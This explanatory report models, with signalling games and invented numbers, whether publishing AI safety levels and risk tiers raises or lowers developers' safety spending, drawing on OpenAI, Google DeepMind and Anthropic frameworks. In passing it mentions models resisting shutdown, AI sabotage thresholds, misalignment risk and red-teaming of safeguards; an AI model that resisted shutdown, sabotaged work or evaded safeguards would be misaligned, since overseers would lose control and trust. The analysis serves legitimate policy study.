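# How public reporting of AI safety levels and risk tiers affects developers' spending on safety

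## What do safety levels and risk tiers report, and why might reporting them change safety spending?

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. Many publish the result only as a numbered safety level or a tier with a name like High or Critical. Categorical disclosure means publicly reporting which of a few ordered classes a model or developer falls into, without the underlying score.

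On 1 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in its statement *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical class for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, a model in this class can find previously unknown security flaws and use them to attack many well-defended systems without a person directing each step. Will publishing this classification lead OpenAI to spend more on safety, or less?

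Customers and regulators who learn that a model is dangerous can press its developer for stronger protections, and the developer may then spend more. But some developers spend on safety partly to show outsiders that they are careful. If a published level or tier already convinces outsiders of this, the developer can save that money.

The effect of publication is distinct from the effect of the danger itself. OpenAI's managers would have known Astra's test results even if they had told nobody. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first said publicly that it could not rule out the Critical class for Astra, and explained that it was disclosing this to be open with the public and security specialists. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described its work on stronger safeguards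 as more urgent and named three causes, none of which was publication: Astra's possible rating, rapid progress in its own research, and a recent security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The classes that three developers use

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists twelve developers that have published one. One of the common elements is the capability threshold, the point at which an ability would pose severe risk and call for new protections. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build classes around such thresholds in very different ways.

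OpenAI defines its capability levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, covers three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capability and cybersecurity. An earlier version had four levels, from Low to Critical, and version 2 keeps only the top two, High and Critical. OpenAI describes High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to open unprecedented routes to it. Systems that reach High must have safeguards, and those that reach Critical need stronger ones. However, Fortune (2025) reported when the framework came out that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite of the framework was under way.

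Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses Critical Capability Levels, defined as levels at which models may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures" (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Version 3.1 of 17 April 2026, added another kind of level in certain domains, the Tracked Capability Level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses a model against both kinds. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level, so outsiders cannot assume that the laboratory has spent nothing on safety for a model below that level.

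Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has changed its classes the most. It introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023 as part of a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original design as a series of capability levels, matching protections for each level, and a promise to pause if Anthropic could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. The ASL label at first covered both models and protections, but Anthropic limited it to protections in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) therefore defines ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures.

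The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic uses ASLs only for protections it already maintains. The ASL-3 protections include automatic filters against dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls. For future, more capable models, Anthropic lists four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the risk is under control. It no longer fixes a list of controls in advance because it found such lists too rigid. It also does not promise to follow its own recommendations for the industry if others do not, reasoning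 that a developer who paused alone would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

A class can also apply to a company's overall progress rather than to a single model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared its threshold for automated AI research met because of what it expected from future models. The system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards) for its newest released model was dated the day before, and in it Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold.

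### What a higher class means

The labels look alike, but they measure different things.

| What the class measures | Example | What a higher class means | Can safety spending move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability before safeguards | OpenAI's High and Critical; Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels | More harm is possible if protections fail | Hardly, because safeguards do not count |
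| Safeguards or effort | Anthropic's ASLs since October 2024 | Stronger protection | Yes, directly |
| Risk left after safeguards | Anthropic's judgements of "low" risk in its Risk Reports | More danger remains | Yes, if the spending works |

A move from High to Critical means that a model could do more harm if misused, while a move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 means that its safeguards are stronger. Developers usually strengthen safeguards when a model becomes more dangerous, so an outsider who hears only that a company has moved to ASL-3 learns of stronger safeguards and has reason to suspect that the model is more dangerous. The move alone doesn't show whether the model is safer overall.

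Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, attempts to measure the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Anthropic argues, for example, that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions) is low, and that some kinds of catastrophic harm are only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. These ratings are part of a long argument and are less strictly defined than fixed tiers. They also require more judgement than a capability test does, because the assessor has to estimate how well every safeguard works.

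Developers also report effort in other ways. Anthropic publishes safety goals with target dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways past the company's own safeguards, on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. A reader could not infer from this report of completed work how dangerous the company's models are.

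Journalists can easily confuse these meanings. Fortune wrote of "high risk" and "critical risk" models under OpenAI's framework, but both of OpenAI's thresholds refer to capability. If OpenAI doubled its spending on safeguards for Astra, the model would stay in the Critical class, and a reader who thought the class measured remaining risk would give the company no credit. If the class measured safeguards instead, the same spending could earn a better label.

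### Who reads the reports, and what they can do

Business customers can refuse a model, ask for contract terms that shift losses to the developer, or demand an outside audit before they connect it to their own systems. They may also welcome a high capability class. For example, a security firm that wants a model to find flaws in its own software has reason to prefer one rated Critical.

Investors can sell shares, charge more for capital, question management about possible lawsuits, or carry on as before. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its stock-market debut on 19 November 2026, nine days after the filing about automated research and one day after more than 1,000 signatories publicly criticised the risks it was taking. This sum doesn't show whether the warnings cost the company anything, because nobody can observe the price investors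 would have paid without them.

Regulators have the strongest tools, including compulsory audits, fines and, where the law allows, bans on release. GovAI traces frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union partly to developers' voluntary frameworks, and some of these rules legally require reporting. Audits, contract terms, liability and regulation together make up scrutiny, the outside pressure that raises a developer's private return on safety investment.

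Rivals also read the reports. They can match a developer's safeguards, or they can take its results as proof of what is possible and speed up their own work. Anthropic has promised a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is markedly better than its own and no more costly to adopt. Fear of helping rivals also limits what developers publish. In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted review of the pace of Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, partly on the ground that the details could show others how to go faster. OpenAI, by contrast, complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold to comparable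 standards.

Employees can hold their managers to a published safety level or risk tier, and they often know more than any outsider. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 staff, who can compare the public version with the private one and report a breach of the policy, anonymously or by name. Staff can also resign, which hurts a company that competes for a small number of researchers.

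### Safety investment and lower risk

Safety investment means the money, staff and computing power a developer commits, and the release delays it accepts, to reduce the harm its models may do. Only some of it would appear under "safety" in a company's accounts. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent extra computing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 further employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

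All these figures describe inputs or activity. A count of 18,000 repairs does not show how serious the flaws were or how many remain, and a delay reduces risk only if people use the time well.

Safety spending and risk can rise together. Suppose a model would have a 4 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent half of those disasters, leaving a risk of 2 in 1,000. The developer's next model is more capable, and its risk without safeguards would be 20 in 1,000. The developer doubles its safety spending and now prevents three quarters of the disasters, but the remaining risk is still higher than before, at 5 in 1,000. It would be higher still without that spending, so spending is worth studying in its own right.

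### Types, beliefs and signals

Economists use signalling games to study situations like this, in which one side knows more than the other. In a used car sale, for example, the seller knows whether the car is sound or faulty, but the buyer does not. This private knowledge is called the seller's type. The buyer starts with a prior belief, such as that seven in ten cars of this age and price are sound.

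Now suppose the seller of a sound car offers a one-year warranty. This costs the seller little because the car will seldom need repair, whereas the seller of a faulty car would have to pay for many repairs. The incentive to offer a warranty is therefore type-dependent, meaning it differs between the two types of seller. If the warranty would cost the seller of a faulty car more than it adds to the price, only sellers of sound cars will offer it, and buyers can tell the two apart. Offering the warranty is an example of signalling, which means taking a visible, costly action that outsiders read as evidence of one's type. The result is a separating equilibrium, in which the two types act differently and nobody would gain by changing only their own choice.

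A one-week warranty would cost either seller almost nothing, so both would offer it, and the buyer would still believe that seven cars in ten are sound. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which all types act alike and outsiders learn nothing. Pooling can also mean that nobody offers a warranty, perhaps because buyers are already so trusting that offering one would barely raise the price.

An AI developer is in roughly the seller's position. Its type may be how risky its model is, or how costly the model is to make safe. A long release delay or an outside review could serve as its warranty. OpenAI says its September 2026 pause in training and evaluation came at "a real competitive cost". A signal needs this sort of cost, although the company may have paused simply to make its systems safer. Unlike a warranty, which leaves the car as it was, safety investment can reduce harm as well as persuade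 outsiders. And unlike the seller, the developer may be unsure of its own type. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that one of its models had not crossed a research threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective.

Suppose, finally, that a garage inspects every car and posts Pass or Fail on the windscreen. The seller of a sound car no longer needs a warranty to show buyers that it is sound, so spending on warranties falls. The seller of a faulty car used to benefit from buyers' doubt but may now have to repair the car to sell it at all, so spending on repairs rises. The net effect on spending depends on how many sellers there are of each type, what buyers believed before the inspection, and whether the garage will inspect a car again after a repair. If Fail stays on the windscreen even after a repair, and buyers have no other way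 to check the work, the seller has little reason to pay for it.

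## How do prior beliefs and differences between developers decide whether reporting raises or lowers spending?

In the garage example, inspections cut spending on warranties and raised spending on repairs, so total spending could rise or fall. Nobody appears to have published an economic model of the same problem for AI developers, in which a developer knows how risky its AI system is, reports a tier and chooses how much to spend on safety. Standard economic theory still gives some answers, and three examples with invented numbers show how they depend on what outsiders believed before the report and on what safety work costs each developer.

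### Models of AI developers that come close

The nearest model of safety spending is in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). One company supplies a language model to several competing businesses and chooses how much to invest in its safety. Each business then negotiates an access fee, decides whether to add its own safety training, and competes for customers. The supplier bears none of the losses from accidents but still has a reason to invest, because businesses pay more for a model that causes fewer of them. Tsoy finds that the supplier may invest too little, since the fees return only part of the investment's value to the others. However, the businesses already know how much the supplier has invested when they negotiate, so they would learn nothing from a published tier. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, which the tiers are mainly meant to address.

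*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) deals with a different policy, a legal minimum on safety investment. In its model, a weak minimum can lead to less safety than no minimum. Tsoy does not find this effect and attributes it partly to the earlier paper's simple cost curve, so the direction of a result can depend on a seemingly minor technical choice.

In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two AI laboratories each hold private evidence of danger and decide whether to fund a costly safety project and whether to show their evidence to the other. Disclosure in the model reaches only a rival that may suspect exaggeration, whereas public safety levels and risk tiers also reach customers, investors and regulators.

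### When a report replaces a costly signal

Suppose an AI model is either low-risk or high-risk, and its developer knows which but customers do not. Customers pay $10 million multiplied by the probability they give to the model being low-risk, so they pay $10 million if they are certain it is low-risk, $5 million if they think the chances are even, and nothing if they are certain it is high-risk.

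Before release, the developer can bring in outside testers for as many weeks as it likes, and customers can see how long the testers stay. Each week costs a low-risk developer 1 and a high-risk developer 2, because testers raise more problems at the high-risk developer and its staff need longer to answer them.

Suppose customers take s weeks of testing as proof of low risk and anything less as proof of high risk. A high-risk developer earns nothing if it skips the testing and 10 − 2s if it copies the low-risk developer, so copying stops being worthwhile once s reaches 5. A low-risk developer earns 10 − 5 = 5 if it tests for five weeks and nothing if it doesn't test. The result is a separating equilibrium in which low-risk developers test for five weeks and high-risk developers do not test. Longer periods, up to ten weeks, would also separate the two, but low-risk developers would then spend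 more on testing than they need to set themselves apart.

Now suppose every developer publishes its type in a report that customers believe. A low-risk developer can earn 10 without testing, so it stops. A high-risk developer was not testing anyway. If 60 per cent of developers are low-risk, average testing falls from three weeks to none.

The example has the same structure as Michael Spence's 1973 model of education and jobs. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) sets out a version in which a worker is worth either 1 or 2 to an employer, and education costs the more able worker half as much as the less able one. The more able worker buys one unit of education and the less able worker buys none. In this version, education doesn't make workers more productive, so society loses nothing if employers find another way to recognise ability. Safety testing is different if it finds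 real faults and the developer repairs them, because the public loses that protection when the testing stops.

A trusted report removes the most testing when testing costs a high-risk developer only slightly more than a low-risk one. The number of weeks a low-risk developer must test to set itself apart is the prize, 10, divided by the high-risk developer's weekly cost. If that cost were 5, two weeks would be enough. If it were only 1.2, the low-risk developer would have to test for more than eight weeks. If the two developers' costs were equal, testing could not distinguish them, and low-risk developers would have no reason to test just to signal their low risk.

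In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) calls this problem fakeability, meaning how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for. She argues that a company's statement of ethical commitment signals ethical intent only if it reliably accompanies ethical behaviour. Outside testing is harder to fake, though a developer could still choose lenient testers.

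Some visible spending would continue after a trusted report because it also benefits the developer in other ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes signals with "reducible costs", which the sender pays up front but can recover over time. One of its examples is investment in AI models that are easier to interpret. If such models are also easier to repair and sell, a developer has reason to keep building them after customers know the developer's type.

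Trusted reporting also doesn't remove the testing that the law requires. Suppose the law makes every developer test for two weeks, and a high-risk developer would test for up to five more weeks to pass as low-risk. Without a trusted report, a low-risk developer has to test for seven weeks to distinguish itself. A trusted report reduces that to the two weeks the law requires.

The report must also give customers the information that the testing provided. OpenAI's Critical class doesn't take safeguards into account, so a customer who knows Astra's class still doesn't know how well OpenAI controls the model. OpenAI could therefore still gain from a long period of outside testing.

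### Prior beliefs and the choice between equilibria

The testing example has another equilibrium, called a pooling equilibrium, in which nobody tests. Suppose 90 per cent of developers are low-risk. When nobody tests, customers can't tell which developers those are, so they pay every developer 9. If customers would take any unexpected testing as a bad sign, no developer gains by starting. A trusted report can't reduce testing here because nobody is doing any. Predicting a report's effect therefore requires knowing which equilibrium developers and customers were in before it, and economists disagree about how to work that out.

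The most common method is the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987. It rules out any equilibrium that depends on outsiders drawing an implausible conclusion from an unexpected action. Suppose that, in the market where everybody earns 9, one developer tests for 0.6 weeks. A high-risk developer could not gain from this, because it would earn only 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 even if the test convinced customers that its model was low-risk. A low-risk developer could earn 10 − 0.6 = 9.4. Customers should therefore conclude that a developer who tests for 0.6 weeks is low-risk, and once they do, low-risk developers will want to test. The same argument rules out pooling no matter how rare high-risk developers are, which leaves only the five-week separating equilibrium.

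Zeng explains an objection by the economist Joseph Stiglitz. If customers take 0.6 weeks of testing as proof of low risk, they must also take no testing as proof of high risk. A high-risk developer that does no testing then earns 0 instead of 9, so it will pay for 0.6 weeks. Low-risk developers have to test for longer and longer to distinguish themselves, until they reach five weeks. They end up earning 5 instead of 9, even though customers had very little to learn to begin with.

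Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite proposed an alternative in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993), the "undefeated" refinement, which compares whole equilibria with each other. Schmidt and Buell (2014) give a practical shortcut in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, which is to check whether the best type would earn more by pooling or by separating. If the best type and the other types all prefer pooling, pooling is the expected outcome.

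In the testing example, a low-risk developer earns 5 by separating and 10 times outsiders' prior probability of low risk by pooling at zero testing, so it prefers pooling when that probability is above one half. A high-risk developer always prefers pooling because it earns nothing by separating. The undefeated refinement therefore predicts five weeks of testing by low-risk developers when outsiders think low risk is less likely than high risk, and no testing by either type when they think it is more likely.

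| Prior belief in low risk | Average weeks of testing before reports, intuitive criterion | Average weeks before reports, undefeated refinement | Average weeks after trusted reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Under the intuitive criterion, the predicted reduction in testing from reports is largest in the table at a prior of 0.9, but under the undefeated refinement, the predicted reduction at that prior is zero.

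The boundary is one-half because a week of testing costs a low-risk developer 1 and a high-risk developer 2. If it cost a high-risk developer 5, a low-risk developer could distinguish itself with two weeks of testing and keep 8, so it would go on signalling until the prior passed 0.8. A larger difference in costs makes signalling cheaper and allows it to continue at higher priors.

Zeng adds that the undefeated refinement often leaves several possible outcomes in games of this kind, and proposes another criterion, persuasiveness. In Spence's model and similar ones, persuasiveness selects the equilibrium in which the best type earns the most. In the testing example, it gives the same predictions as the undefeated refinement, with pooling above one half.

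Schmidt and Buell tested the two older methods, the intuitive criterion and the undefeated refinement, in an experiment with people. Participants played either a firm that knew whether demand for its products was big or small, or an investor who did not. The firm chose how many stores to open, and the investor valued the firm after seeing this number. A firm with big demand could prove its prospects by opening more stores than it needed, just as a low-risk developer can test for longer than it needs to. The undefeated refinement predicted participants' choices better than the intuitive criterion did, especially among those who said they understood the game well. Firms whose choices matched the undefeated refinement's predictions also received higher payoffs from investors.

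Earlier experiments had found support for the intuitive criterion, but none had tested the undefeated refinement. One laboratory study about opening stores is weak evidence of how AI companies behave, but it gives a reason to doubt that well-trusted developers spend heavily just to prove they deserve the trust. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list further methods, including models in which outsiders see signals with some error. That assumption fits AI developers fairly well, since customers usually have only a rough idea of how much safety work a developer has done.

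### When a report redirects scrutiny

Outsiders cannot see much of a developer's safety work, so the developer cannot use that work as a signal. It may still do the work if it expects audits, lawsuits or fines. In that case, a report can change spending by changing which developers outsiders scrutinise.

Suppose scrutinising a developer costs outsiders 2. It saves them 5 if the developer's model is high-risk and nothing if it is low-risk. Scrutiny is then worthwhile when the probability of high risk is at least 2/5, or 0.4.

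Each unit of safety work saves a developer 4 in fines, damages and lost contracts, but only if the developer is under scrutiny. Doing e units of work costs e²/2, so a small addition costs e per unit, which rises with the amount already done. A developer under scrutiny therefore adds work until this cost equals the saving of 4, at e = 4, and a developer that escapes scrutiny does none.

If outsiders believe that 30 per cent of developers are high-risk, then without reports they scrutinise nobody, and average safety work is 0. Trusted reports show which developers are high-risk, so outsiders scrutinise that 30 per cent. Each of those developers then does 4 units of safety work, and the average rises to 1.2.

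If outsiders instead believe that 60 per cent of developers are high-risk, they scrutinise all of them, and every developer does 4 units of safety work. Trusted reports then show which 40 per cent are low-risk. Those developers stop doing safety work, so the average falls from 4 units to 2.4.

The same report about the same kinds of developer can raise or lower spending, depending on what outsiders already believe. It raises spending if they suspect no one, because it can only add pressure on developers, and lowers spending if they already suspect everyone, because it can only relieve that pressure. The switch is abrupt. Reports add 1.56 units of spending on average when the prior belief in high risk is 0.39, and remove 2.36 when it is 0.41.

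In both markets, high-risk developers never do less safety work after the reports, and low-risk developers never do more. Suppose that a unit of work prevents 5 units of harm at a high-risk developer and 1 at a low-risk developer. In the worried market, average harm prevented is 13.6 units before the reports (0.6 × 4 × 5 plus 0.4 × 4 × 1) and 12 after them. Spending falls by 40 per cent, but the harm it prevents falls by only 12 per cent.

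These results depend on outsiders being able to scrutinise as many developers as they like. Suppose there are 100 developers, 60 of them high-risk, and a regulator has staff for only 40 audits. Without reports, it picks 40 developers at random, about 24 of them high-risk, and tells them in advance. With reports, it can audit only high-risk developers. Total safety work is 160 units in both cases, but with reports all of it goes into the more dangerous models.

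These results also depend on scrutiny starting suddenly at 0.4. Trusted reports replace a middling belief about every developer with certainty that some are high risk and others are low risk. Suppose scrutiny grew slowly at first and then faster, so that a developer did 4 units of safety work times the square of the believed probability of high risk. With an even prior, every developer would do 1 unit without reports, and the average with reports would be 2. If scrutiny grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so that a developer did 4 units times the square root of that probability, reports would lower the average from about 2.8 to 2. The average would stay the same only if safety work rose in a straight line with that probability and developers had the same costs.

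### When safety work costs some developers more

Now assume that scrutiny does rise linearly with suspicion. Let m be what a developer saves per unit of safety work. It equals m_low when outsiders are certain that risk is low, m_high when they are certain that it is high, and a weighted average of the two otherwise. Let μ be the prior belief that risk is low. Doing e units of safety work costs ke²/2, so a larger k means more expensive work. A developer stops when the next unit costs as much as it saves, at e = m/k.

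Without reports, every developer faces the same scrutiny:

μ × m_low + (1 − μ) × m_high

When a share μ of developers are low-risk, trusted reports reduce scrutiny of each low-risk developer by (1 − μ)(m_high − m_low) and increase scrutiny of each high-risk developer by μ(m_high − m_low). Weighted by each group's share of developers, the decrease and the increase both equal μ(1 − μ)(m_high − m_low), so reports shift scrutiny from low-risk to high-risk developers without changing the average.

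Each unit of scrutiny produces 1/k units of safety work. The change in average safety work is therefore:

μ(1 − μ)(m_high − m_low)(1/k_high − 1/k_low)

Reporting raises average spending if safety work is cheaper for high-risk developers, because they then respond more strongly to scrutiny, and lowers it if the work is cheaper for low-risk developers. Suppose μ = 0.5, and scrutiny is worth 2 per unit when outsiders are sure a developer is low-risk and 6 when they are sure it is high-risk. Without reports, every developer faces scrutiny worth 4 per unit.

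| Costs | Developer | Safety work without reports | Safety work with reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk developer has cheaper work (k_low = 2, k_high = 1) | Low-risk | 2 | 1 |
| | High-risk | 4 | 6 |
| | Average | 3 | 3.5 |
| Low-risk developer has cheaper work (k_low = 1, k_high = 2) | Low-risk | 4 | 2 |
| | High-risk | 2 | 3 |
| | Average | 3 | 2.5 |

Outsiders' prior beliefs affect how much reporting changes spending, but not whether it raises or lowers it. The effect is largest when outsiders consider the two types of developer equally likely. It shrinks as they become more certain of either type, because they then learn less from a report. When safety work is cheaper for the high-risk developer, reporting adds 0.5 units at μ = 0.5 but only 0.18 at μ = 0.9.

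Safety work may be more expensive for high-risk developers or for low-risk ones. A very capable model may need several layers of protection where a weaker one needs a simple filter, so each reduction in risk would cost the high-risk developer more. But some developers may be high-risk because they have neglected cheap precautions, in which case the next precaution costs them little. The testing example assumed that high-risk developers face higher costs, at 2 per week compared with 1 for low-risk developers. If their costs are also higher for invisible work, and scrutiny rises steadily with suspicion, reports reduce both visible and invisible safety work.

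Reporting can lower average spending and still prevent more harm. When safety work is cheaper for low-risk developers, reports cut their work from 4 units to 2 and raise high-risk developers' work from 2 to 3. Suppose again that a unit of work prevents five times as much harm at a high-risk developer. Average harm prevented then rises from 7 to 8.5, even though average spending falls. In this case, it would rise whenever a unit of work prevented more than twice as much harm at a high-risk developer. A regulator who looked only at the industry's total safety budget would wrongly conclude that reporting had failed.

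In the earlier example, where scrutiny started suddenly at 0.4, the difference in costs determines how much reports change safety work, but not whether they raise or lower it. Reports could only add safety work below 0.4, because nobody was doing any, and could only reduce it above 0.4, because everybody was already under scrutiny.

The shape of the cost curve also matters, as Tsoy's disagreement with the earlier paper suggests. With costs of ke²/2, doubling scrutiny doubles safety work. If costs rose more steeply, at ke³/3, safety work would rise only with the square root of scrutiny. Two developers with identical costs (k = 1) would then do 2 units each without reports. With reports, the low-risk developer would do about 1.4 units and the high-risk developer about 2.4, an average of 1.93. Reports would therefore slightly reduce safety work even without a difference in costs between developers.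 Average spending would still rise, from about 2.7 to 2.9, because the high-risk developer's extra units are the most expensive.

### When the signal is a price

A low-risk developer in the testing example signals by doing safety work, so a report that replaces the signal also removes the work. In Daughety and Reinganum's *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, a firm signals through its price instead, and disclosure can increase investment in safety.

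The firm knows whether its product is safe, but buyers do not. A safe product costs more to make, while an unsafe one leads to more compensation claims. The firm can pay an independent third party to verify its product's safety or let buyers infer it from the price.

The following numbers are invented but fit the model's formulas. Each unit costs 5 if the product is safe and 4 if it is unsafe, including expected compensation. The number of units sold is 14 minus the price when buyers think the product is safe, and 12 minus the price when they think it is unsafe. An unsafe firm does best by charging 8, selling 4 units for a profit of 16. If buyers could see safety directly, a safe firm would charge 9.5 and make 20.25.

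Buyers cannot see whether a firm is safe, so a safe firm has to charge a price, here 12, that an unsafe firm would not want to copy. An unsafe firm that charged 12 would sell 2 units at a margin of 8 and make 16, no more than it makes already. The safe firm also sells 2 units, but at a margin of 7, so it makes 14.

The safe firm is now less profitable than the unsafe one, so a firm that has yet to develop its product has no reason to invest in making a safe product more likely. Daughety and Reinganum point out that it would even invest to make a safe product less likely.

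Suppose that verification costs 5. If it is voluntary, a safe firm will pay for it because it then makes 15.25 rather than 14. An unsafe firm saves the fee and makes 16, so firms still have no financial reason to invest in safety. If the law makes every firm pay for verification, the unsafe firm's profit falls to 11 while the safe firm still makes 15.25, so investing in safety now brings a return. Mandatory verification may look like a waste of money once the product exists, but it can be worthwhile when its effect on earlier research is included.

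Liability changes this result. Suppose courts make firms pay for most of the harm they cause, so that a unit costs 5 if the product is unsafe and 4 if it is safe. A safe firm can then signal its safety with a low price, about 6.7, because an unsafe firm would earn too little per sale to gain from copying it. The safe firm earns about 19.6 and the unsafe firm 12.25. Since a safe firm earns more with or without disclosure, mandatory disclosure matters much less for whether the firm invests in safety at all.

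Daughety and Reinganum accept that safe products typically earn low profits in models where price signals quality, and that reasonable changes to the model remove this result. For example, if buyers eventually learn how safe a product is, safety can be profitable in the long run even if it loses money at first. Their argument for disclosure is therefore strongest where accidents are rare and buyers learn slowly. The severe harms that AI developers' tiers describe meet these conditions, since a careless developer may go years without a disaster.

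Daughety and Reinganum's model also differs from Spence's in timing. In the testing example, a developer already has its type when it decides how much to spend, and a report means it no longer has to spend to prove that type. Daughety and Reinganum's firm invests before it knows its type, and disclosure makes a good type worth having. For an AI developer, both effects could occur with the same AI model. The prospect of publishing a good result may encourage safety research early in development, and the good result may later make lengthy testing unnecessary.

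Daughety and Reinganum also consider a small group of buyers who ignore the price and keep their prior beliefs. Optimists in this group think every product is safe unless the firm discloses otherwise. They benefit both unsafe and safe firms, because a safe firm no longer needs such an extreme price to stand out. They also give safe firms less reason to disclose. Something similar happens in the testing example. If a fifth of customers always assume low risk, a high-risk developer earns 2 without any testing and has less reason to copy a low-risk developer's testing. The low-risk developer then needs only four weeks of testing to distinguish itself, so a trusted report can eliminate less testing.

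### When the developer doesn't know its own type

All these examples assume that a developer knows more than outsiders about how good it is at safety. In practice it may be nearly as unsure as they are, particularly with a new kind of AI model. Economists study this situation with career-concerns models, which began with Bengt Holmström's work. In these models, a manager and her potential employers both learn about her ability by watching her results. She works hard because good results raise her future pay.

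The same can be true of a developer. Suppose outsiders judge its skill from its safety record, which is the sum of its skill, its effort and luck. The developer gains 10 for each unit of skill outsiders think it has, and e units of effort cost it e²/2. If skill and luck vary equally across developers, outsiders will attribute half of any difference between its record and the record they expected to skill. One more unit of effort then raises their estimate of its skill by half a unit, which is worth 5, so the developer puts in 5 units. Outsiders expect this effort and allow for it, but if the developer put in less, its record would be worse than they expected and they would think it less skilled.

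Now suppose an independent body publishes a rating of the developer's skill that is as reliable as the safety record. Outsiders give equal weight to the rating, the record and their prior beliefs, so the record counts for a third instead of half, and effort falls to 3.3 units. If the rating were perfect, outsiders would ignore the record and the developer would make no effort to improve its reputation. Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole compared different kinds of information in models like this one and found that better information can weaken effort.

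Better information about the record raises effort instead. If outsiders could cut the variance due to luck to a quarter of its original level, they would attribute 80 per cent of a good record to skill, and effort would rise from 5 units to 8.

A published category gives a developer more reason to strengthen its safeguards if it measures how well they held up against determined attackers, because effort can change that result. If the category instead rates the developer's underlying skill, the developer has less need to demonstrate that skill through safety spending.

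### Conditions and predicted signs

All the predictions in the table assume that outsiders believe the report. The testing, scrutiny and cost examples also assume that a developer cannot reach a better class by spending more. This is roughly true of classes based on capability but not of classes based on safeguards.

| Condition before reporting | Predicted change in average safety work | Assumptions that carry the result |
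|---|---|---|
| Low-risk developers do visible safety work to set themselves apart | Falls | The work costs high-risk developers more, and the report answers the same question as the work |
| Most outsiders already trust developers, and nobody signals | None | Developers and outsiders settle on pooling, as the undefeated refinement predicts and the intuitive criterion rules out |
| Outsiders are too trusting to scrutinise anyone | Rises | Scrutiny starts at a fixed level of suspicion, and outsiders have the staff for it |
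| Outsiders suspect and scrutinise everyone | Falls | Scrutiny stops for developers that report low risk |
| Scrutiny rises steadily with suspicion, and safety work is cheaper for high-risk developers | Rises | Safety work rises in proportion to scrutiny |
| Scrutiny rises steadily with suspicion, and safety work is cheaper for low-risk developers | Falls, though harm may fall too | Safety work rises in proportion to scrutiny |
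| Firms signal safety through high prices, and liability is light | Rises if disclosure is mandatory | Firms invest before they know how safe the product will be, verification is costly, and buyers do not learn the truth later |
| Developers and outsiders are both still learning how skilled each developer is | Falls if the report rates skill; rises if it makes the safety record more reliable | Developers work partly to improve their reputation |

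## What difference does it make that reports give a category and not an exact score?

In most of the examples so far, a developer could not reach a better category by spending more. It can if the category measures safeguards or effort, as Anthropic's ASLs do. With this kind of category, a developer gets no reward for most improvements and a large reward for the one that takes it over the threshold, the boundary between two categories. An exact score would give a small reward for every improvement.

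### The reward needed to cross a threshold

As in the earlier cost examples, e units of safety work cost a developer ke²/2, and each unit brings it a private benefit of m. Without categories, it therefore does e0 = m/k units. Its payoff is m·e0 − k·e0²/2, which equals k·e0²/2 because m = k·e0.

If the developer does T units instead, enough to reach the threshold, its payoff before any reward is k·e0·T − kT²/2. The cost of moving up is the difference between the two payoffs:

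k·e0²/2 − k·e0·T + kT²/2 = k(T − e0)²/2

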